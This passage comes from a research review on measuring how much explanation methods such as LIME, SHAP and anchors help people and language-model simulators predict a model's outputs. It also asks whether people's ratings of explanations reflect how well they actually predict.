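Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. On those 90 items, the explanation raises the simulator's accuracy from 70% to 98%, a gain of 28 points. On the other 10, accuracy falls from 60% to 50%. The ordinary gain over all 100 items is 24.2 points. The adjusted gain is only ½ × (28 − 10) = 9 points, because the 10 items that don't leak count for half of the score.

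The correction rightly keeps leaking items, because a good explanation often suggests the output, as the highlighted words in Nguyen's experiment did. It only prevents an explanation method from scoring high mainly by leaking often.

Sorting explanations by whether they leak the model's output works poorly when almost all of them do. LIME's full display reveals the model's output for nearly every census record, so the non-leaking group in Chen and colleagues' experiment might have contained only a few records or none. The sorting also depends on the program used as the simulator, since a stronger program may be able to infer the output from an explanation when a weaker one cannot.

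### Hiding explanations during the test

A simpler remedy is to take the explanations away before the test, as Hase and Bansal did with people. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues (2022) built a test around this idea with a program in place of the people. A student model learns to imitate a teacher, the model being explained. One version of the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, and another also learns from explanations. Both then predict the teacher's outputs for new inputs without explanations, and the researchers measure the value of the explanations by the difference in accuracy.

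An explanation that only states the output doesn't raise the score, because the student already has the outputs during training and gets no explanations afterwards. The score rises only if the student learns something from the explanation that applies to other inputs.

The test may still be a poor guide to what people would learn. According to Chen and colleagues, Pruthi and colleagues applied it to sentiment analysis and question answering, and their results for student models differed significantly from those for people. A student model learns by making many small adjustments to its parameters, while a person reading explanations tries to form a few memorable rules, so explanations that suit one may not suit the other.

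### Language models as simulators

A language model can take a prediction test from instructions and examples in its prompt, without special training. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* used this approach with classifiers for six sets of texts, including film reviews, news articles and short biographies. In each trial, a language model read 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with explanations, and then predicted the outputs for 20 new texts without explanations. This is close to Hase and Bansal's forward test. The researchers also balanced right and wrong outputs across the 40 texts.

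Four language models served as simulators. LIME explanations significantly improved the predictions of Qwen-3.5-9B, significantly worsened those of Llama-3.1-8B, and made no significant difference for the other two. LIME came first in a comparison with nine other methods that assign importance to words, but on average it beat each of them by less than half a percentage point, and none of the differences was significant.

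This agrees with the human studies of text, in which LIME did not clearly help people either. But the simulators may not have been using what they read, so the result doesn't establish that the explanations contain little that applies to new texts. The simulators scored above 70% on several of the datasets when they knew only the task and the class names, with no examples, outputs or explanations.

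A score of 70% is surprisingly high for a balanced test, where always giving the true label would get only 50%. To reach 70%, a simulator must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Some texts seem to lead a classifier and a language model to the same wrong answer, and balancing the test cannot prevent this.

On long film reviews from IMDB, the simulators mostly classified the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. With only the class names in the prompt, each simulator gave the true label more than 90% of the time. Whatever the prompt contained, they agreed with the classifier on only 45% to 53% of reviews. Telling a simulator to reproduce the classifier's outputs, even where it would disagree with them, did not solve the problem and generally lowered the scores.

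Explanations of very different quality could also lead to the same score. To explain why the classifier labelled some biographies "dentist", one method listed terms such as "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for the label, while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. The simulator was right 71.2% of the time with both methods on a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons.

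### Naming the class

Researchers can stop a simulator from relying on its own knowledge of the task by hiding the names of the classes. The prompt then uses labels such as "Class 0" and "Class 1" instead of "surgeon" and "dentist", so the simulator has to work out what they mean from the examples and explanations. *ConSim* introduced this for explanations based on concepts, which are groups of related words or ideas that a classifier has learned to use.

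*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested the change with a deliberately empty explanation, which gave the name of the class as the concept. "Class 0", for example, was explained as "surgeon". This reveals nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons, but it scored 2.2 points higher than the best genuine method and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. When the class names were visible, the empty explanation scored only 0.2 points higher than no explanation, which was not a significant difference.

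Hiding the names therefore stopped simulators from doing well just by classifying the texts, but they could instead succeed by decoding the labels. Hiding class names in the explanations as well would not be enough, because a list containing "D.D.S." and "teeth" reveals "dentist" almost as clearly as the word itself.

These results come from simulators with at most 15 billion parameters that answered without step-by-step reasoning, and larger models may make better use of explanations. The explanations made the clearest difference on short comments with easily confused labels, such as "anger" and "annoyance". The classifier did poorly on these comments, and simulators could not easily guess its output from their general knowledge.

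### Sentences and single words

Explanations helped the simulator much more in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Quoted sentences added 10 to 17 points, although single words added almost nothing. The explained models answered questions about a Wikipedia passage. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, saw the passage, a question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The explanations came from a method related to SHAP, which measures how the answer changes when parts of the passage change.

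A single word probably carries too little context to help. Adding important words to the quoted sentence reduced the gain to 8 or 9 points, which is harder to explain. The longer explanation contained everything in the shorter one, so the loss must come from how the simulator used it. Presentation also affected the gain, which was only about 2 points when a language model rewrote the selected evidence as a fluent sentence.

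The simulator, GPT-5-mini, could read the whole passage in every condition, so a quoted sentence added no information about the passage. The quotation did show which part the model had relied on, but for a different question. The gain might partly come from a change in how GPT-5-mini answers after reading a quotation, which would have little to do with the model it was supposed to predict.

The study gives this doubt some support. It also ran a version of the student test, and the student that learned from quoted sentences did not show the same pattern of gains as GPT-5-mini. Only the models' written step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the students' predictions. The comparison covered just three models, so it is not strong evidence, but the conclusion about quoted sentences did depend on which test was used.

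Even the benefit of written reasoning was largely not specific to the model being explained. Reasoning written by Llama-3 improved predictions of Llama-3's answers by 24.0 points. When the researchers gave the same reasoning to GPT-5-mini and asked it to predict the answers of the other two models, the average gain was still 18.2 points, so about three quarters of the benefit carried over to models that had not written the reasoning. In one example, the reasoning was that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. That helps a simulator realise that a question about the Eastern office has no answer, and any competent model would probably respond the same way.

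### People and language models with the same explanations

Language models can only stand in for people if the two respond to explanations in similar ways. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested both on yes-or-no questions. People who read GPT-4's explanations gained only 2 points in accuracy, or 14 more right answers out of 700. Two language models, one stronger than the other, made the same kind of predictions about GPT-4 and two other models. The explanations raised the stronger one's accuracy by about 15 points and the weaker one's by about 30.

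All three results were in the same direction, but the gain for the language models was 7 to 15 times as large as the gain for people. The individual predictions did not match well either. On the questions that people had answered, the language model made the same prediction as they did 60.1% of the time before the explanations and 59.1% afterwards, compared with about 50% if both had tossed coins.

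Part of the difference in the gains may come from the scoring. People had to predict an answer every time, whereas the language models first had to decide whether they could infer the answer, and apparently could decline to guess. On one set of questions the weaker language model scored 40.5% before it saw any explanations, which is worse than a coin toss and makes sense if abstentions counted as errors. If they did, an explanation that only led the model to guess more often would raise its score.

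The explanations also helped people and language models on different types of question. People gained most, 6 points, when the edit added background facts to the question. The stronger language model gained little there and did especially well when the edit changed a word such as "all" to "some", where people improved by only 2 points. The differences between types are uncertain for people, who made 100 predictions per type, but they give no reason to think that a language model can identify the explanations people would find useful. A language model used as a simulator may still help researchers discard explanations that contain nothing relevant before they pay for a study with people.

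### What a failed prediction implies about faithfulness

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between an explanation's faithfulness, its usefulness and its plausibility, which is whether it seems coherent and understandable to people. Prediction tests measure usefulness for one task. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness. This only makes sense if the reader can use whatever the explanation contains and has no other way to find the answer.

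An explanation can be completely faithful and still be useless to a reader. A printout of every parameter in Hase and Bansal's census network would describe its calculations exactly, but nobody could use it to predict the network's output. In a less extreme case, the hotel-review study's highlights for the logistic regression showed the model's actual weights but did not clearly improve people's predictions.

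An explanation can also be wrong about why the model gave its output without lowering the test score. In Chen and colleagues' census test, a program that read only the estimated output would have scored just as well if LIME's weights had been shuffled among the features at random. Chen and colleagues warn that their method takes no account of faithfulness. A program could also succeed with an explanation that always named the opposite of the model's output, because it would learn to reverse the answer, but a person who trusted the explanation would be wrong every time.

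Even when nothing leaks, prediction scores are not very sensitive to faithfulness. Suppose an explanation applies to 40% of the test inputs, and readers recognise and use it on 70% of those. They then use it for 28 of every 100 predictions and guess the other 72, getting half of those right on average. They score 64% (28 + 36) if the explanation is right every time they use it, and 58.4% (22.4 + 36) if it is right only 80% of the time. That difference of less than 6 points would be hard to detect in a study like Hase and Bansal's, where the typical margin of error was about 10 points.

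A researcher can check LIME's faithfulness without readers by measuring how well its formula matches the model's outputs on new altered copies of the input. If the formula fits well and people still cannot predict the model, the explanation may cover too little or be too hard to use, or the test inputs may lie outside the range the explanation covers. If the formula fits badly, improving the display will not make the explanation reliable. Without this check, a failed prediction test shows that the explanation did not noticeably help those readers with that task, but it is only weak evidence that the explanation misrepresents the model.

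## Whether people can tell which explanations help them

Many researchers ask people to rate explanations instead of running a prediction test, because a rating takes a few seconds and a test takes a lot of work. Ratings can replace the test only if people can tell which explanations improve their predictions.

### Ratings in Hase and Bansal's study

The students in Hase and Bansal's study predicted the model's outputs and also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Hase and Bansal told them to give high ratings to explanations that showed the model's reasons, even if its output was wrong. The table gives the average ratings with 95% confidence intervals.

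| Method | Text | Tabular |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.78 ± 1.47 | 5.36 ± 0.63 |
| Composite | 4.47 ± 0.58 | 5.10 ± 1.04 |
| Prototype | 4.45 ± 1.02 | 4.20 ± 0.82 |
| Anchors | 3.86 ± 0.59 | 4.99 ± 0.71 |
| Decision boundary | 3.85 ± 0.60 | 4.61 ± 1.14 |

On census records, LIME had the highest rating and the largest gain in accuracy. The composite display had the second-highest rating but the smallest gain of the five. Decision-boundary explanations had the second-lowest rating and the second-largest gain.

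Across the five methods, the rank correlation between average rating and estimated gain is 0.4 on text and 0.3 on tabular data. These correlations, calculated for this report, are weak evidence because with only five methods even a correlation of 0.9 would not be statistically significant. The order of the methods by rating is also uncertain, because most students saw only one method and had nothing to compare it with, and students who found a method equally helpful may have given it different ratings.

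### Ratings and correct predictions

Hase and Bansal also tested whether students' ratings of explanations predicted which individual answers would be correct. In the second round of the counterfactual test, students rated the explanation of the original input and predicted the model's output for the edited version. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. On tabular data, the change was between −2.6 and 5.3 points.

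Both intervals include zero, so the study provides no clear evidence that ratings predict correct answers. But a modest link is still possible, and Hase and Bansal write that they have not ruled one out. At the middle of each interval, a little over 1 point, people who rate an explanation 6 would be right about 5 points more often than people who rate it 2. At the upper end, the difference would be about 20 points, which would make ratings quite useful.

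The rating question may also have been a poor match for the prediction test, because it was about the original output and the test was about an edited input. A student could reasonably give a high rating to an anchor that no longer applied after the edit. The analysis also counted correct answers instead of improvements, so an item that was easy without an explanation counted as a success.

### What the *Anchors* students expected

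The students in the *Anchors* study used both LIME and anchors. In a poll, 21 of the 26 preferred anchors, and 24 said they would be more precise with them. Their forecast was mostly right for the group as a whole. User precision was higher with anchors in four of the six comparisons, and LIME led by less than 3 points in the other two. However, the students' forecast was only about precision, not about how many outputs they could predict.

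The poll is weaker evidence that individual students could judge their own performance. The two who expected to be more precise with LIME were actually more precise with anchors, and Ribeiro and colleagues do not report how many of the other 24 were right. If anchors made nearly everyone more precise, a student could have answered correctly by naming the method that felt easier. Students' preferences also did not always match their expectations, since at least three expected to be more precise with anchors but did not prefer them.

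The students were supposed to predict only when very confident, so their predictions show their confidence more directly. By this measure, their confidence was more reliable after one anchor than after one LIME explanation on three of the four tasks.

### Feeling able to predict a model

Ratings might work better if the questions were about prediction. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire for this purpose in *Perceived System Predictability*. People rate six statements from 1 to 7, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

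In one experiment, 200 people studied how a program classified sentences as positive or negative, predicted its output for new sentences and then completed the questionnaire. Some saw a heatmap that coloured the important words, some saw the same information as a bar chart, and others saw no explanation. The researchers also added different amounts of random noise to the program's word scores.

The correlation between people's questionnaire scores and the number of outputs they predicted correctly was 0.05. With 200 people, the 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.19, which rules out a strong linear relationship but not a weak one. People who saw heatmaps felt better able to predict the program than people who saw bar charts, but the format had no detectable effect on their predictions. Noise made people predict less accurately but didn't make them feel less able to predict. A developer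 who relied on the questionnaire would have chosen heatmaps and overlooked the harm from the noise.

In a statistical model that also included trust, time spent and other factors, higher questionnaire scores went with moderately more correct predictions, while higher trust went with fewer. People who found the program predictable also tended to trust it (correlation 0.56), so the two effects may largely cancel out in the simple correlation. Schuff and colleagues note that Hase and Bansal did not find ratings predictive, but that the scales and settings differ too much to draw a general conclusion.

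They suggest that participants felt they understood the program because they could judge the sentences themselves. This would be a particular problem with film reviews, since almost everyone has an opinion about whether a sentence is positive. Answers to the same questionnaire had differed between groups in an experiment with an invented shape classifier, where people had no such opinions to rely on.

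### Overestimated understanding

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested for it in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, using SHAP explanations of a random forest that estimated a borrower's risk of default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with values that raised the risk shaded red and values that lowered it shaded blue. They could load more requests or enter an invented one to see the model's estimate.

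Forty people took part with a researcher present, and 107 took part online. They rated their own understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that they knew the relative importance of the features. The average ratings were:

| Stage | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing outputs without explanations | | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
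| After describing in writing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test with eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In six of the eight test questions, participants chose which of five ranges contained the model's estimate. In the other two, they chose which of three requests had the highest or lowest estimated risk. People who took part with a researcher answered 2.85 questions correctly on average, and those who took part online answered 2.66. Random guessing would average 1.86.

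People lowered their ratings after seeing the test results but not after taking the test, so they apparently could not tell from their own attempts how badly they were doing. Writing an explanation lowered the ratings significantly only in the group with a researcher, which also spent much longer on the task. The online group was more confident in its predictions, although its answers were further from the model's estimates.

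The final ratings may not be accurate, though. Some people may have lowered theirs too far because they did not know what score to expect. Three correct answers out of eight is well above chance on this test, although it sounds poor. On average, even online participants who got five right lowered their ratings.

The study also had no group that took the test without seeing explanations, so although it shows that people overestimated how well they would do, it can't show whether SHAP improved their predictions. The initial rise in the online group's ratings from 4.33 to 4.75 may partly reflect the extra time they spent with the model.

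### When confidence tracks accuracy

People's ratings of explanations may be more reliable when the explanations are accurate. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves. The class depended on whether a short section of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap was supposed to mark that section. The heatmap's overlap with the correct section was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group.

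Participants predicted 69.0% of the outputs correctly with fully accurate heatmaps, 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. Their ratings of the explanations correlated with how accurately they predicted outputs only in the group with fully accurate heatmaps. This is a serious limitation because people who use a real model cannot check whether its explanations are accurate.

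The missing correlation has a simpler cause in the two groups with the least accurate heatmaps. If everyone had guessed on all 20 test items, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 11 points. The actual figure was about 13 points in both groups, so there was little real difference in ability for ratings to correlate with. At 85% overlap, the standard deviation was 18 points, so some people were clearly better at the task than others, but with only 51 people in that group, the study could have missed a weak correlation.

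The relationship between confidence and accuracy can also reverse from one explanation method to another. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people used explanations to work out the goals of programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error. More confident answers were more often correct with a method called DSE, but less often correct with one called OAD. Identifying a goal is different from predicting an output, but the result suggests that researchers cannot assume confidence relates to accuracy in the same way for every explanation method.

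### Preferences and effort

People's preferences also depend on the task. In the experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, the preference between explanations that showed similar meals and those that listed ingredients reversed between tasks, and so did trust. People who were predicting the AI's answers trusted it more with similar meals (3.55 against 3.40 on a five-point scale), while people making their own decisions trusted it more with ingredient lists (3.68 against 3.44).

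Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the reversal. People predicting the AI's decisions had to study the explanations, and they rated the ingredient lists as more demanding. People making their own decisions could skip the explanation and follow the advice. When 11 other people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, 8 preferred similar meals, as in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay closer attention.

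In these experiments, people's ratings of how well they understood the AI matched their performance. People who saw explanations with the AI's advice said they understood its recommendations better than people who saw the advice alone (3.84 against 3.67), and they made more correct decisions (74% against 68%). Neither ratings of understanding nor overall accuracy differed between the two kinds of explanation, ingredient lists and similar meals. Ratings of trust and preference were misleading, because people trusted and preferred the ingredient lists but caught more of the AI's errors with similar meals.

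### When ratings are worth collecting

Ratings measure how people experience an explanation, including how tiring it is and whether they would want to use it. This matters because an explanation that helps in a test is of little use if people won't read it at work. If two methods produce similar prediction scores, a developer can reasonably choose the one people find easier.

Ratings can also help developers find faulty explanations. In Buçinca and colleagues' prediction task, participants judged after each question whether the AI had relied on appropriate examples or ingredients. They said yes about 80% of the time overall, but only about half the time when the examples or ingredients were wrong. Although participants missed many of the faults, a low rating would give a developer a reason to check that explanation.

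Using ratings together with a prediction test can reveal overconfidence that neither measure would show alone. Schuff and colleagues cite a similar problem in teaching, where students in active classes learned more than students in lectures but felt they had learned less. An explanation that raises people's confidence without improving their predictions could make them less likely to check what the model does.

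People's answers depend on when they are asked. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of group recommendations, asks people whether they can predict the model both before and after a six-question test, and uses the later answers in its main analysis. Chromik and colleagues' results suggest that taking the test alone may change those answers very little. To find out whether people revise their opinion of an explanation, researchers would also have to show them their scores.
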